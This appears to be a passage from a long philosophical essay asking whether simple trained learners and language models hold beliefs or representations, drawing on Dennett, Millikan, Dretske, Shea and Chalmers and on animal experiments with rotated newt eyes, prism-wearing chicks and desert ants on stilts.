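A state can represent something without being a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask whether a language model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses these marks to decide what to write. They set four standards for such marks, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

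*Accuracy* requires the marks to be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. A state that marked sentences by whether they are true in *The Lord of the Rings* could be perfectly consistent, but it would fail this requirement.

*Coherence* requires the marks to be consistent with one another when someone negates, rewords or combines sentences. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that appeared to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein found that the probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate when the set included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even after some training on other negated sentences. What the probes detected did not reliably change when "not" reversed the truth of a sentence.

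*Uniformity* requires the same kind of mark for every subject. Marks and Tegmark, also in 2023, found cases where the direction in a model's activations that separated true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative statements. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity. These results come from models that are now several generations old.

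*Use* requires the marks to affect the output the way beliefs should. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, and a researcher changes its mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. The model should now recommend something else, such as holding a newspaper overhead. If it still recommends the umbrella to keep the user dry, the state the researcher changed was probably not the model's belief about umbrellas.

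Uniformity differs from the other criteria. Herrmann and Levinstein say that they include it partly to help researchers, who would struggle to read a model that marked truth differently for every subject. But a model's beliefs need not be easy to find, and a model that marked truth in a hundred ways might track it just as well as one that used a single way.

Both learners are too simple to meet the coherence standard in more than a trivial way, because neither can combine "left pays better" with any other thought. B's averages can be used to answer a few questions consistently, such as whether left pays more than right and whether left pays more than half the time, while w can be used to answer only the first.

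### Belief without a matching part

Applying any of these standards means looking for a belief among the parts of a system. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. They look inside language models because the behavioural evidence is limited and the models' workings are unusually accessible. The first reason was stronger in 2024, when models mostly produced text, than it is for today's agents.

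Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) gives the classic account of how a system can have a belief without an internal part that corresponds to it. He argues that the best way to beat a good chess computer is to ignore its circuits and program and work out what a rational player with its information and goals would do. He calls this the *intentional stance*, and contrasts it with the *design stance*, which predicts a system's behaviour from how its parts function. We use the intentional stance on animals all the time. If a mouse can see a cat by the left hole and cheese by the right one, we expect it to go right. We credit it with beliefs about the cat and the cheese, and with the belief that it had better not go left if there is a cat there.

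Dennett then says we could just as well leave out that last belief and give the mouse a rule that takes it straight from "cat on the left" to avoiding the left, and the predictions would be the same. The novice's belief about plugs differs from the expert's rule for checking them in the same way. Cummins took this to be the difference between believing something and merely executing an instruction, but from the intentional stance it is only a choice between two ways of describing the same behavior.

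Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, discusses Dennett's case of two robots that each behave as a woman called Mary would. One robot, Ruth, has internal processes that closely match Mary's. The other, Sally, produces the same actions by a quite different method, although her errors and delays may not match Mary's. Attributing Mary's beliefs to either robot predicts its actions equally well. Suppose that Ruth has a state that stands for "the bank closes at five" and that nothing in Sally does. If believing is only being predictable in this way, then Sally believes that the bank closes at five even though no part of her represents it.

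Dispositional accounts reach the same result in a different way. In the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's version, believing something means being disposed to act and react broadly as we expect a believer to. Someone who believes that the bank closes at five will hurry at half past four, say "five" when asked when it closes, and be surprised to find it open at six. The account doesn't require a single inner state that produces all these dispositions.

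Dispositional accounts also handle partial cases well. Someone who has moved the kitchen bin may correctly say where it is now, yet keep dropping teabags in the old spot for a fortnight. Schwitzgebel would say that this person is in between believing and not believing. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests treating language models similarly when their answers depend on the wording of the question. Schwitzgebel's dispositions include conscious reactions such as surprise, which a machine may lack. Chalmers has therefore proposed "belief\*", a version of belief that sets questions about consciousness aside.

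### Can such views tell a belief from a reflex?

These views may count too many things as beliefs. If behaving as though something were true is enough for belief, then a person who blinks at an approaching hand believes that it is about to hit them, and a pupil that narrows in bright light believes that the light is harmful.

Dennett can answer that a belief, unlike a reflex, leads to different movements in different circumstances. He imagines a mouse that has learned to take four steps forward and press a bar with its nose. If the experimenter moves the bar an inch further away, a mouse with only a fixed chain of movements will take four steps and jab its nose into the air. Dennett expects a real mouse to take a fifth step, as we would predict if it wanted food and believed that pressing the bar would bring it. The blink fails this kind of test, because people still blink when a friend waves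 a hand near their face, even though they know, and would say if asked, that the friend won't hit them.

So these views can separate clear cases of belief from clear cases of reflex, but only given a wide enough range of situations. Dennett complains that a Skinner box, the standard apparatus for training animals to press levers, leaves the animal almost no choice of sensible movements, so a belief and a trained movement look alike. A and B also look alike in the two-lever box until someone swaps the payoffs.

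After the swap, we could still say that A wants food and believes that the left lever gives more of it, and we would predict every press correctly. An observer who assumes that A notices whether food arrives will wrongly expect it to change levers. But Dennett says that when people surprise us, we first suppose that they missed some information, and only later that they are irrational. Frozen A does miss information, because it doesn't register whether food arrives.

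But this description of A predicts nothing that "A presses left" doesn't, and it may lead people to expect more of A than it can do. Dennett recommends the intentional stance where predicting a system from its design is impractical, but A is easy to predict from its design. A dispositionalist would add that A has only one of the many dispositions that go with believing that left pays better, and lacks the others, such as trying the right lever after a long run of failures on the left.

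There is no sharp line between a belief and a large collection of reflexes. Dennett considers a creature that draws a certain kind of inference about some subjects and not about others. We could describe it with a separate rule for each subject. As the gaps multiply, our predictions become more cumbersome, until we stop assuming that the creature is rational and predict its behavior from its design. A builder could go the other way, adding reflexes one at a time until the intentional stance became useful for predicting the result. On these views, there would be no definite point at which the thing became a believer.

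That seems acceptable as an account of the word "belief". It is less helpful for predicting what a system will do in an untried situation. Dennett himself points out that successful predictions from the intentional stance don't confirm any particular hypothesis about a system's design. Ruth and Sally may agree in every case so far and differ in the next, and the only way to find out in advance is to look at how they work.

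### Are weights representations?

Chalmers thinks that AI systems can have *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or wanting something to be the case, without components built for that purpose. He also applies a looser version of the idea to systems without minds. He suggests that a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

On Chalmers's account, a neural network's *dispositional* beliefs, the kind people can hold even while asleep, would be in its weights, and its *occurrent* judgements, which are active at the moment, would be in its activations. He describes a 2022 experiment on GPT-J, an early language model, in which researchers found a layer that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and adjusted it so that the model said "Rome" instead. The model then also told people who wanted to see the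 tower to fly to Rome, as though its belief had changed. But if this was a belief, it was patchy, because the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

Weights like these plausibly hold representations, because the network can use what they store to answer different kinds of questions. No single weight has to represent anything. Learner A is an extreme case of the opposite, because its one weight has only one use.

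It isn't even clear which attitude w would be. Chalmers stresses that we need to know a system's attitude to a proposition as well as the proposition itself, because an AI system that believes that banks often refuse loans to some group is very different from one that has this as a goal. The thermostat has a reading, which changes with the room's temperature, and a setting, which stays where someone put it. B's averages are like the reading, but A's weight w is at least as much like the setting as the reading. That would make w closer to the goal of pressing left than to a belief about what the left lever yields.

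If we swap B's two averages after long practice, it will press the worse lever until experience corrects them. If we instead reverse the rule that chooses between them, so that B prefers the lever with the lower average, it will press the worse lever indefinitely, however accurate its averages become. The first change gives B a false belief, and the second gives it a different goal. In A, reversing the sign of w has exactly the same effect on every later press as reversing the rule that turns w into presses, so nothing in trained A distinguishes a mistake about the levers from a preference for the worse one.

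None of these philosophers discusses the two learners, so the verdicts below come from applying their accounts. For Dennett and Schwitzgebel, the verdict is about the whole learner rather than one of its states.

| Account | A, with its weight w | B, with its averages |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | Not a representation, only a disposition | Disputed: a tiny model or a relay with a memory |
| Shea | Only if its training history counts | A representation |
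| Harding | Fails in one frozen learner, passes across many | A representation |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Not a belief | Not a belief, though slightly closer |
| Dennett | May count as believing, but saying so is idle | Believes, for observers who don't know its program |
| Schwitzgebel | Hardly believes at all | Has a few of the right dispositions |
| Chalmers | A thin attitude, perhaps a goal | A thin but belief-like attitude |

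Chalmers thinks that there are several notions of belief and that disputes about which is the real one are partly verbal. That seems right about some of these differences, especially the one between accounts based on what a state does and accounts based on how the whole learner behaves. But whether the training procedure will still be there to correct w when the payoffs change is a factual question.

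B's averages track only how often food follows a press of each lever, not how much difference the press makes. If a timer released food with probability 0.8 whatever B did, both averages would settle near 0.8 and B would keep pressing, because it has no average for waiting to compare them with. The belief that pressing produces food is therefore a built-in assumption in B, as it is in A. B could represent that belief if it sometimes waited and kept a third average for the results, because the gap between that average and the others would depend on whether pressing made food more likely.

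## Does a history of selection or training give a mechanism content?

Learner A's weight w suits the levers A practised on, although nothing in the box affects it any more. On some accounts, w can stand for "left pays better" only because of how it got its value. Biologists have long made a similar claim about inherited traits, which also suit conditions the animal itself may never have encountered.

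The purple-throated carib, a Caribbean hummingbird, has such a trait. The males' bills match the short, straight flowers of one plant, and the females' long, curved bills fit the long, curved flowers of another. A female's bill grows into the right curve even if she gets no information about the flower while it develops. Shea (2012), in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, attributes the match to natural selection. On his account, birds with better-fitting bills left more offspring, so the shape of the bill now carries information about the shape of the flower.

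### Knowledge of ancestral conditions

In a 1941 essay on Kant, the zoologist Konrad Lorenz argued that our inborn ways of perceiving fit the world for the same reason that a horse's hoof fits the steppe before the foal is born. Critics of the idea of innate traits objected that every trait also depends on the environment. Human skin, for instance, develops normally only if the diet contains vitamin C. As Shea recounts, Lorenz replied that the environment can help cause a trait without supplying the information that fits the trait to the world. Vitamin C helps build skin, but it would do so whatever the skin had to withstand.

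Evolutionary psychologists have applied this argument to the mind. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby use the term *dedicated intelligence* for a system's ability to solve a fixed set of problems that its ancestors faced repeatedly. In human colour vision, one of their examples, a banana looks yellow at noon and at sunset, although the light it reflects at sunset is mostly red, because our visual system compensates for natural changes in daylight. It can't compensate for the sodium lamps in many car parks, which make red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that the circuits for colour vision "embody knowledge" of natural light but not of sodium light.

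Some of the knowledge they ascribe to such systems is causal. They describe the system behind food aversions as knowing that nausea is usually caused by something eaten recently, and that a novel food is a more likely cause than a familiar one. They also insist that a dedicated intelligence need not represent a goal. For example, a tick has a circuit running directly from its smell receptors to its motor neurons, which makes it drop from its tree when it smells butyric acid. Only mammals give off butyric acid, so the tick usually lands on something whose blood it can drink.

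Selection can build in only certain kinds of belief. Cosmides and Tooby (2000) argue in *Consider the Source* that a rule of behaviour can evolve only if it suits conditions that held across most of a species' range for many generations. The !Kung San of southern Africa poison their hunting arrows with the larvae of a local beetle that is toxic only at that stage of its life. That fact is too local for selection to have built in knowledge of it, so each hunter has to learn it.

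In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, extends the argument from skills to motives. Human curiosity responds to particular features of problems, and he calls it "an implicit representation of knowledge" that ancestors who enquired in this way left more descendants. He thinks one could, in principle, convert all such drives into explicit beliefs held by a creature that wanted only to reproduce. That creature would eat fatty food because it believed fat helped it leave descendants, and would stop if it learned otherwise. But humans eat fat because they like it, and nobody had a concept of inclusive genetic fitness, the measure of reproductive success that selection favours, before the twentieth century.

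Curiosity seems to encode the belief Yudkowsky describes. It is less clear that curiosity represents that belief, since nothing in a curious ape stands for how many descendants its ancestors left. The belief also isn't implicit in Dennett's sense, because it doesn't follow from anything the ape explicitly represents.

It is also hard to say which belief selection has built into a mechanism. Curiosity benefited our ancestors only because puzzles often had answers, because investigating them was rarely fatal, and because there was enough oxygen for their brains to work. Colour vision depends on both the spectrum of daylight and the transparency of air. Cosmides and Tooby themselves point out that selection tends not to build into a mechanism what its surroundings reliably supply. So if a mechanism's history gives it content, we need some way to pick out that content from the many conditions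 on which its success depended.

### Millikan's theory of content

Since 1984, the philosopher Ruth Millikan has developed the best-known theory of this kind. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* sets it out in stages.

The argument that selection or training gives a mechanism content begins with functions. The function of a trait is the effect that explains why selection kept earlier traits of the same type. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because that is why animals with hearts did better. A function in this sense doesn't depend on what a trait can do now. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, emphasises that a device may have a function that its own structure prevents it from performing, as when a heart is too malformed to pump.

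A representation passes between two mechanisms with such functions, one that produces it and one that uses it. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers hide. A mechanism in the first beaver produces the splash, and a mechanism in each of the others uses it. The second mechanism's function is to keep its beaver out of danger.

On Millikan's theory, the content of the splash is the condition that explains why hiding kept beavers safe on past occasions. Hiding helped only when danger was near, and otherwise wasted time and energy, so the splash means that danger is near.

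A complete explanation of the mechanism's success would mention many conditions, including that gravity stayed constant. Millikan's theory picks out one of them by using the least detailed explanation that still accounts for the success, though people might disagree about how much detail that requires.

A beaver's splash can mean danger even if there is usually no danger. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, points out that most blinks keep nothing out of the eye, but the few that did were enough for the reflex to spread. Similarly, if beavers hid from nothing nine times out of ten, the splash would still mean danger, though it would be false those nine times.

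On this theory, a signal's content depends on what its user needs rather than on what triggers its producer. David Papineau takes the same view of monkeys' alarm calls in *Teleosemantics* (2016), where the behaviour of the monkeys that hear a call determines what it means. The choice matters in Artiga's example of red-backed salamanders, which search less for food when the water contains certain odours, mostly from predatory snakes. The detector responds to an odour, but searching less helped only when a predator was near, so for Millikan the salamander's internal signal means that a predator is near. On theories where content depends only on what the detector has the function of detecting, the signal might just mean that the odour is present.

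On Millikan's theory, not every built-in assumption is a representation. The cornea works only because it bends light more than air does, but no mechanism in the eye produces the cornea's shape as a signal for another mechanism to use. But w might be a representation, if training can confer functions as selection does. The training procedure sets w, and the rest of A uses it to choose a lever. Pressing left worked better in training because the left lever gave more food, so w would mean that the left lever gives more food. It would become false if someone swapped the amounts of food the levers give.

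### States that describe and command at once

A shopping list specifies what to buy, and an inventory records what someone has bought. If the basket doesn't match the shopping list, the mistake is in the basket, but if it doesn't match the inventory, the mistake is in the inventory. Millikan argues that some states both describe how things are and direct what to do, and calls them *pushmi-pullyu representations* after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

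Her main example is a hen's food call. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it means something like "come here and eat". It can perform that function only if there is food where the hen is, so it also means "here's food". The call presumably leads directly to action, without the chick first forming the belief that there is food over there, then recalling that it wants to eat, and finally inferring that it should go.

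Millikan considers such states more primitive than beliefs and desires. To use a state that only describes, an animal must combine it with a goal, and to use one that only commands, it must combine it with facts about how to carry out the command. Both require some capacity for inference, which a chick doesn't need to follow a call. The theory therefore fits w, which looked as much like an instruction to press left as a record of which lever gives more reward. On her view, w can be both without having a separate part for each.

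A reflex could have content in the same way. When an object approaches the eye, a sensory mechanism sends a signal to the muscles that close the eyelid, and selection kept both because they sometimes protected the eye. By Millikan's definitions, the signal seems to mean both "something is about to hit the eye" and "shut", and the tick's smell signal would likewise mean "mammal below" and "drop". Millikan mentions the blink only to show how often a function can go unperformed.

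Artiga argues that the theory implies more than its supporters want. It requires every representation to have a user whose function is to produce some effect. If a state commands whatever effect it has the function of making its user produce, then every representation commands something. Even ordinary beliefs would be pushmi-pullyu states, which both describe and command. Artiga leaves open whether to give up pushmi-pullyu states or revise the theory.

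Ward (2026) proposes a stricter test for commands. Directive states are supposed to explain how a system reaches the same outcome in different conditions, so a state counts as directive only if we can separate its contribution from any particular behaviour. The hen's call may well pass, because chicks in different places must take different routes to the food. The signal behind the blink seems to fail, because it always leads to the same movement. A's weight fails for the same reason, unless we describe pressing left as an outcome that A could reach in several ways.

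Even on the generous reading, the tick's signal means only that there is a mammal below. The tick also relies on butyric acid coming from mammals, and on a drop from a branch landing it on whatever is underneath. The signal doesn't represent either of these things, because no state of the tick varies with whether they are true. So on Millikan's theory, a reflex can represent the current situation while the causal belief remains a built-in assumption.

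### Dretske's objection

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske accepted that selection can give an animal's internal states the function of indicating things, but denied that this kind of content explains what the animal does.

Dretske distinguished what triggers a behaviour from what explains why the animal is wired to respond to that trigger with that behaviour. For example, the sound of a bat triggers a moth's dive, and the genes the moth inherited explain why it is wired to dive at that sound. If every bat had disappeared on the day the moth's egg was laid, the moth would still have grown up with the same wiring. Selection explains why so many moths now have this wiring and so few ignore bats.

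Dretske's rat learned to press a lever when a light came on. The connection between seeing the light and pressing formed in this particular rat because pressing brought it food when the light was on. The rat's internal state now causes pressing partly because that state indicated the light. Dretske concluded that a state's content helps explain an individual's behaviour only if the individual acquired the connection by learning.

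He took the premise about selection from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but it doesn't explain why any particular child does. That depends on the child's lessons and abilities.

Karen Neander replied that this comparison leaves out how selection builds complicated traits. The classroom only sorts children who can already read, whereas natural selection works in many rounds, and each round affects which new traits are likely to arise in the next. Suppose a moth needs two mutations to hear bats well, and the second occurs in one in a million births. If only ten moths in each generation carry the first mutation, the two will come together about once in 100,000 generations. If the first mutation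 is useful on its own and selection spreads it to a million moths, they will come together about once per generation. So selection helps explain why any moth ever had both.

Sober could accept this and still maintain that an individual moth has its traits because of what it inherited from its parents and any new mutations. He and Neander seem to be answering different questions. Sober's answer is persuasive when we ask why a particular moth, given its parents, hears bats, but we need Neander's to explain why a moth with such good hearing ever existed.

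Dretske needs only Sober's answer, but it may not support everything he concludes from it. By the time the rat presses the lever, its training is also over and affects the press only through the wiring it left behind, just as past selection affects the moth's dive through genes. The training took place during the rat's own life and the selection came before the moth's, but it isn't obvious why that difference should let content explain the rat's behaviour and not the moth's.

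### Which side gradient descent falls on

Suppose each mouse in a population inherits a fixed habit of pressing only the left lever or only the right one, and leaves offspring in proportion to the food it gets. With the original payoffs, the ratio of left-pressers to right-pressers grows by a factor of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, each generation. If the population starts evenly divided, the ratio is about 135 to 1 after five generations, so more than 99% of the mice press left, even though no mouse has changed its habit.

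Gradient descent moves A in the same direction as selection moves the mice. In the mice, the logarithm of the ratio rises by about 0.98 every generation, however lopsided the population already is. But in A, w, the natural logarithm of the odds of pressing left, rises more slowly as A becomes more likely to press left. Mathematicians can also treat a standard continuous model of selection as gradient ascent if they use a suitable measure of the distance between populations.

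Both processes also work without foresight, through small changes that improve results under present conditions. If someone swaps the payoffs, the mice will return to an even split after five more generations, but only if a few right-pressers are still alive. A has no right-pressers that could die out. Each step of training in effect changed A's habits, and its chance of pressing right gets very small but never reaches zero.

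Gradient descent usually alters a single network, so it is harder to find a counterpart to competition in it. One could describe the possible small steps as competing, with the steepest one winning, but unlike the right-pressing mice, the losing steps never existed.

For Dretske's purposes, this difference matters more than the similarity in the mathematics. A's weight is high because A itself was rewarded for pressing the left lever, so gradient descent belongs with learning. It is also cumulative in the way Neander described, since each step starts where the last one finished. But the case of A doesn't depend on her argument, because every step happened to the same network.

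Not everything about a trained network is due to its own learning. Researchers often train several networks and keep the best. If someone had kept only those of Lange and Sprekeler's thousand networks that tried the uncertain arm, this choice would explain why all the remaining networks explored, but not why any particular one did. Companies also run many copies of a network that they trained only once. A copy has its weights because the original had them, much as the moth has its wiring because of its parents, but the original network, unlike the moth's parents, learned what it passed on.

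Counting as learned doesn't give w the kind of content Dretske was interested in. He started with an internal state that indicates something, such as the rat's state for the light, and asked why learning had made that state cause a movement. A has no such state, because nothing in the box varies from one press to the next except whether food arrives, and frozen A doesn't register that. If we added a lamp that lit up whenever the left lever was working, and an activation in A that was high when the lamp was on, training would strengthen the connection from that activation to pressing left. The activation would come to represent the lamp, and perhaps the working lever. But the belief that pressing a working lever brings food would still be tacit, as it was in the rat.

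Shea argues in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* that neural networks can develop new representations through changes that make no sense as inferences from what the network already represented. Jerry Fodor, by contrast, thought that people can acquire a concept only by testing hypotheses, which they must state in concepts they already have. On Shea's view, training can produce content without involving anything like reasoning, so it could give w a meaning even though nothing in A ever considered whether left brought more reward.

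### Representation in the genome

The tick's smell signal doesn't represent the fact that butyric acid comes from mammals. Shea's proposal might explain where such beliefs are represented. He argues that genes represent the conditions for which selection favoured them, and that the organism reads those genes as it grows.

Shea relies on a model much like Millikan's. When a honeybee returns from a source of nectar, its dance varies with the distance and direction of the flowers. Other bees respond by flying to the corresponding place, which works only if there is nectar there. In the genetic case, the genes in the fertilised egg correspond to the dance, and the whole process of development corresponds to the bees that respond to it. Shea argues that this is more than an analogy, because the machinery that copies and expresses DNA has undergone selection for passing traits down the generations.

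Suppose that selection favoured a gene for a thin coat because the climate was warm. On Shea's account, the gene represents that the environment is warm, but the coat itself represents nothing. If the climate has since turned cold, the gene's representation is false, and the animal still grows a thin coat. Similarly, a female hummingbird's genes both instruct her body to grow a curved bill and indicate that there will be curved flowers. The tick's genes could then represent that butyric acid comes from mammals, since the tick's circuit is useful only if it does.

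Shea (2013), in *Inherited representations are read in development*, argues that this explains things that ordinary talk of selection leaves out. A developing animal can match its environment by relying on its genes or on cues it detects as it grows. In some cases, selection seems to have acted between individuals that relied on the two to different degrees. An animal with a fixed thin coat does well if the climate hardly ever changes, but one that grows a thicker coat in cold weather does better if the climate varies. It is useful to compare genes and cues as sources of information about the same thing.

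For Shea, reading a gene means responding to it by producing the trait for which selection favoured it. Ronald Planer argues in *Are Genetic Representations Read in Development?* (2016) that nothing in development amounts to reading in this sense. Biologists often say that cells "read" genes when they express them as an organism grows, and Planer argues that Shea conflates this meaning with his own. He also argues that Shea wrongly assumes that an ancestor's gene passes on its content to later copies.

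The objection has some force, because a cell responds to the chemistry of a gene and would respond in the same way to an identical gene with a different past. But much the same is true of a bee responding to a dance, and few people would conclude that the dance means nothing. The case for the dance is stronger in one respect, because a bee can check what it learns from a dance against what it already knows, while an adult tick has nothing comparable to check its genes against. Millikan reports that bees ignore a dance that directs them to a place where they have previously found a large body of water.

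Even if Shea is right that the tick's genes represent that butyric acid comes from mammals, those genes have already had their effect by building the circuit. No part of the waiting tick can consult that information, doubt it or draw a conclusion from it.

A trained network roughly matches this arrangement. Engineers usually store its weights in a file, and a program reads the file to set up the running network. Different files produce different networks, and the file for A might represent that left gives more reward in the way that Shea's genes represent warmth. Cummins similarly said that a chess program's file is a representation for the software that reads it, but not for the program as it plays. In A, though, the file and the running network contain the same number, so it is hard to locate the belief in only one of them.

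People inherit practices as well as genes. By about age five, children who watch an adult open a box often copy every step, including those they can see are useless. Chimpanzees leave the useless steps out. Shea suggests that children's tendency to copy everything could help preserve useful practices that nobody understands, such as ways of preparing food whose benefits are too irregular for one person to notice. Families that happened to use the better method would have more surviving children, who would copy it in turn. The method would then encode the belief that it makes the food more nourishing, even if no cook had ever thought so.

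### Swampman and the lucky network

If history gives a state its content, then two physically identical systems can differ in what they represent. Donald Davidson described the most famous example in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, appears to recognise Davidson's friends, and goes home to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts, means nothing by his words because he never learned them, and can't recognise anyone because he has never met anyone.

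Many people find this hard to believe. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the opposing intuition, that Swampman's states plainly have content and any theory that denies it must be wrong. It names Millikan, Papineau, Dretske and Neander among the philosophers whose theories face a problem if the intuition is correct. Millikan has accepted that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs. One defence of this position compares beliefs with functions. A heart-shaped lump that formed by chance might pump blood, but if it stopped, nobody could say it had failed to do what selection kept hearts for.

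Chance could easily produce a copy of A. If someone picks w uniformly at random between −10 and 10, the result has about a 27% chance of pressing left more than 99% of the time. In a network with a thousand weights, each stored in eight bits, the chance that random weights match a particular trained set is one in 2^8000. So a large network with useful weights is almost certainly a product of selection or training, but a single suitable weight is very weak evidence of either.

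Suppose the random draw gives exactly the same w as training did. The trained and lucky copies will have the same chance of pressing left, before and after any swap of the payoffs. The earlier accounts that don't rest on history would treat them alike. On Millikan's theory, only the trained copy's weight represents that left has the higher payoff, and only the trained copy is mistaken after the swap.

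A copy that practised on levers paying 0.51 and 0.50 would mean the same as the original, since its presses also succeeded because the left lever paid better. It is less clear whether this holds for a copy whose programmer typed in the number. If she chose the number because she knew which lever paid better, it could get its meaning from her purpose, as the words in a manual get theirs from the writer's.

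The theory is harder to apply when the history is very short. Suppose a researcher draws a thousand weights at random, tries each one in the box, and keeps the one that gets the most food. The winning weight meant nothing before the test, but now it has at least a simple history of selection, so it may mean that left yields more food, although the number hasn't changed. Millikan could answer that keeping something once is not enough, since functions in her sense depend on a type being reproduced because of what it does. But if the researcher then copied the winner, tried the copies in more boxes and kept copying those that did well, it would be hard to say in which round the weight acquired its meaning.

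We can ignore these differences when predicting what a mechanism will do next, because its present structure and surroundings determine that. But the history matters if we want to learn about the levers from the mechanism. A high w in a copy that practised in the box is evidence that the left lever gave better rewards there, while the same value in the lucky copy is no evidence about the levers.

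## What happens in animals and people when a built-in assumption turns false?

Swapping the payoffs of the two levers showed that learner B revises its averages but trained learner A does not revise its weight. Experimenters can run a similar test on an animal by making one of its built-in assumptions false and watching whether its behaviour recovers.

### Rotated eyes and prisms

The lens of an eye turns the image upside down, so light from above lands on the lower part of the retina. A newt's or frog's aim depends on this. In 1943 the neurobiologist Roger Sperry made the assumption false for a group of newts by rotating each eyeball 180 degrees in its socket, with the optic nerve still attached, and letting it heal there. The newts then moved as though everything they saw was upside down and back to front. If food appeared above them, they lunged downwards, and they kept making this mistake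 for as long as he observed them.

Sperry also cut the optic nerve in newts and, in work he published in 1944, in frogs and toads. Amphibians can regrow this nerve, so the new fibres could have connected to the brain in whatever way helped the animal catch food. Animals with upright eyes regained normal vision, but those with rotated eyes struck in the wrong direction. The fibres from each part of the retina had evidently returned to their old places in the brain, whether or not this helped the animal.

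In a milder disturbance, reported in 1956, the ethologist Eckhard Hess fitted newly hatched chicks with prisms that shifted their view 7° to one side. From 25 millimetres away, that is a shift of about 3 millimetres, enough to miss a grain. The chicks pecked at a nail head set in modelling clay, so each peck left a mark. At a day old, they scattered their pecks widely. A few days later, their pecks clustered tightly beside the nail, while those of chicks with normal vision clustered on it. Hess concluded that a chick inherits its aim and cannot learn to correct it.

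People do correct theirs. Someone who puts on prisms that shift the view by 10° at first reaches about 10° to one side of a cup, but the error mostly disappears over a few dozen reaches. If each reach removes a fifth of the remaining error, the error after n reaches is 10 × 0.8^n degrees, or about 1° after ten. When the person then takes the prisms off, they miss by about 9° in the other direction. This aftereffect shows that something in the motor system had come to track the shift, much as B's averages track the payoffs. If the person had only been aiming to one side deliberately, they could have stopped as soon as the prisms came off.

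The mechanism that adjusts when a built-in assumption turns false can be separate from what the person believes. In a 2006 experiment, Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer rotated the path of an on-screen cursor 45° away from the direction in which people moved their hands. They told participants about the rotation and how to cancel it by aiming at a neighbouring target. Participants hit the right target immediately, but drifted away from it as they continued, because their motor systems kept correcting for the gap between where they aimed and where the cursor went. Their true belief about the rotation did not stop this correction.

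Chicks and people differ less than Hess's result suggests. In 1968 Rossi found that newly hatched chicks wearing prisms did adapt, and showed an aftereffect in the opposite direction. So a chick's aim is not fixed for life, even if Hess's chicks did not adapt in his conditions. An animal that does not revise an assumption in one experiment may only have lacked the time or the right kind of feedback.

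The same could be true of Sperry's amphibians, but the size of the disturbance may matter. If a chick's aim is off by 7°, any small correction in the right direction brings its beak closer to the grain. If a frog's aim is off by 180°, a correction of 10° leaves it 170° off and it still catches nothing, so a learner that improves by small steps would get no reward. People can nevertheless cope with a disturbance of this size. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton spent eight days wearing a lens that turned his view upside down, and by the end he could get about fairly well. But he knew how his view had been changed, which a frog could not know.

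Later work on the clawed frog *Xenopus* found both fixed and adjustable wiring in the same animal. If an experimenter rotates one eye of a tadpole, the direct connections from that eye stay as they were. But an indirect pathway, which brings the two eyes' maps of the world together, rearranges as the animal gains visual experience. So whether a frog can revise what its visual system assumes depends on the pathway involved.

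### Ants on stilts

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* searches for food on a winding path across salt pans with few landmarks, then walks straight back to its nest. It does this by path integration, combining the direction and length of every stretch of the outward journey into a running estimate of where the nest is. The ant judges direction from the sky. In 2006 the biologists Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested how it measures distance.

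Researchers trained ants in Tunisia to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder, they glued pig bristles to the legs of some ants as stilts and cut the legs of others down to stumps. They then gave each ant some food and put it in a parallel channel with no nest. When an ant has walked as far as it expects to, it turns round and paces back and forth, so the middle of its search shows where it expected the nest to be. With 25 ants in each group, the median distance to that point was 10.20 metres on normal legs, 15.30 on stilts and 5.75 on stumps.

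A step counter would do roughly this. Normal ants took strides of about 13.0 millimetres, so 10 metres is about 769 strides. Ants on stilts averaged 14.8 millimetres per stride, so the same number of strides would take them 11.4 metres. Ants on stumps averaged 8.6 millimetres, so it would take them 6.6 metres. A timer fits the results much worse. At the normal speed of 0.31 metres per second, the outward trip takes about 32 seconds. Ants on stilts walked at 0.29 metres per second, so with a timer they would have stopped after 9.4 metres instead of overshooting.

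But 15.30 metres is a lot more than the predicted 11.4. The researchers attributed the gap to the stilted ants' slow pace, and found that the prediction rose to 14.25 metres if they assumed a speed of 0.48 metres per second. This adjustment has some logic, since an ant's stride gets longer as it speeds up, but these ants did not walk at that speed. In a follow-up, the researchers filmed more ants, including a new group that had lost only its feet, and compared stride lengths at 20 strides per second.

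| Legs on the way home | Change in distance predicted from stride length | Change observed | Estimated strides before searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stilts | +31.5% | +50.0% | 1,066 |
| Normal | none | none | 924 |
| Feet removed | −15.1% | −31.9% | 745 |
| Feet and half the shins removed | −27.7% | −43.6% | 727 |

If the ants had only counted strides, all four groups would have taken about 924. Ants on stilts took about 15% more, and ants on the shortest stumps took 21% fewer. Carey's *When Ants Go Marching, They Count Their Steps* is therefore not quite right that ants on stilts took the correct number of steps.

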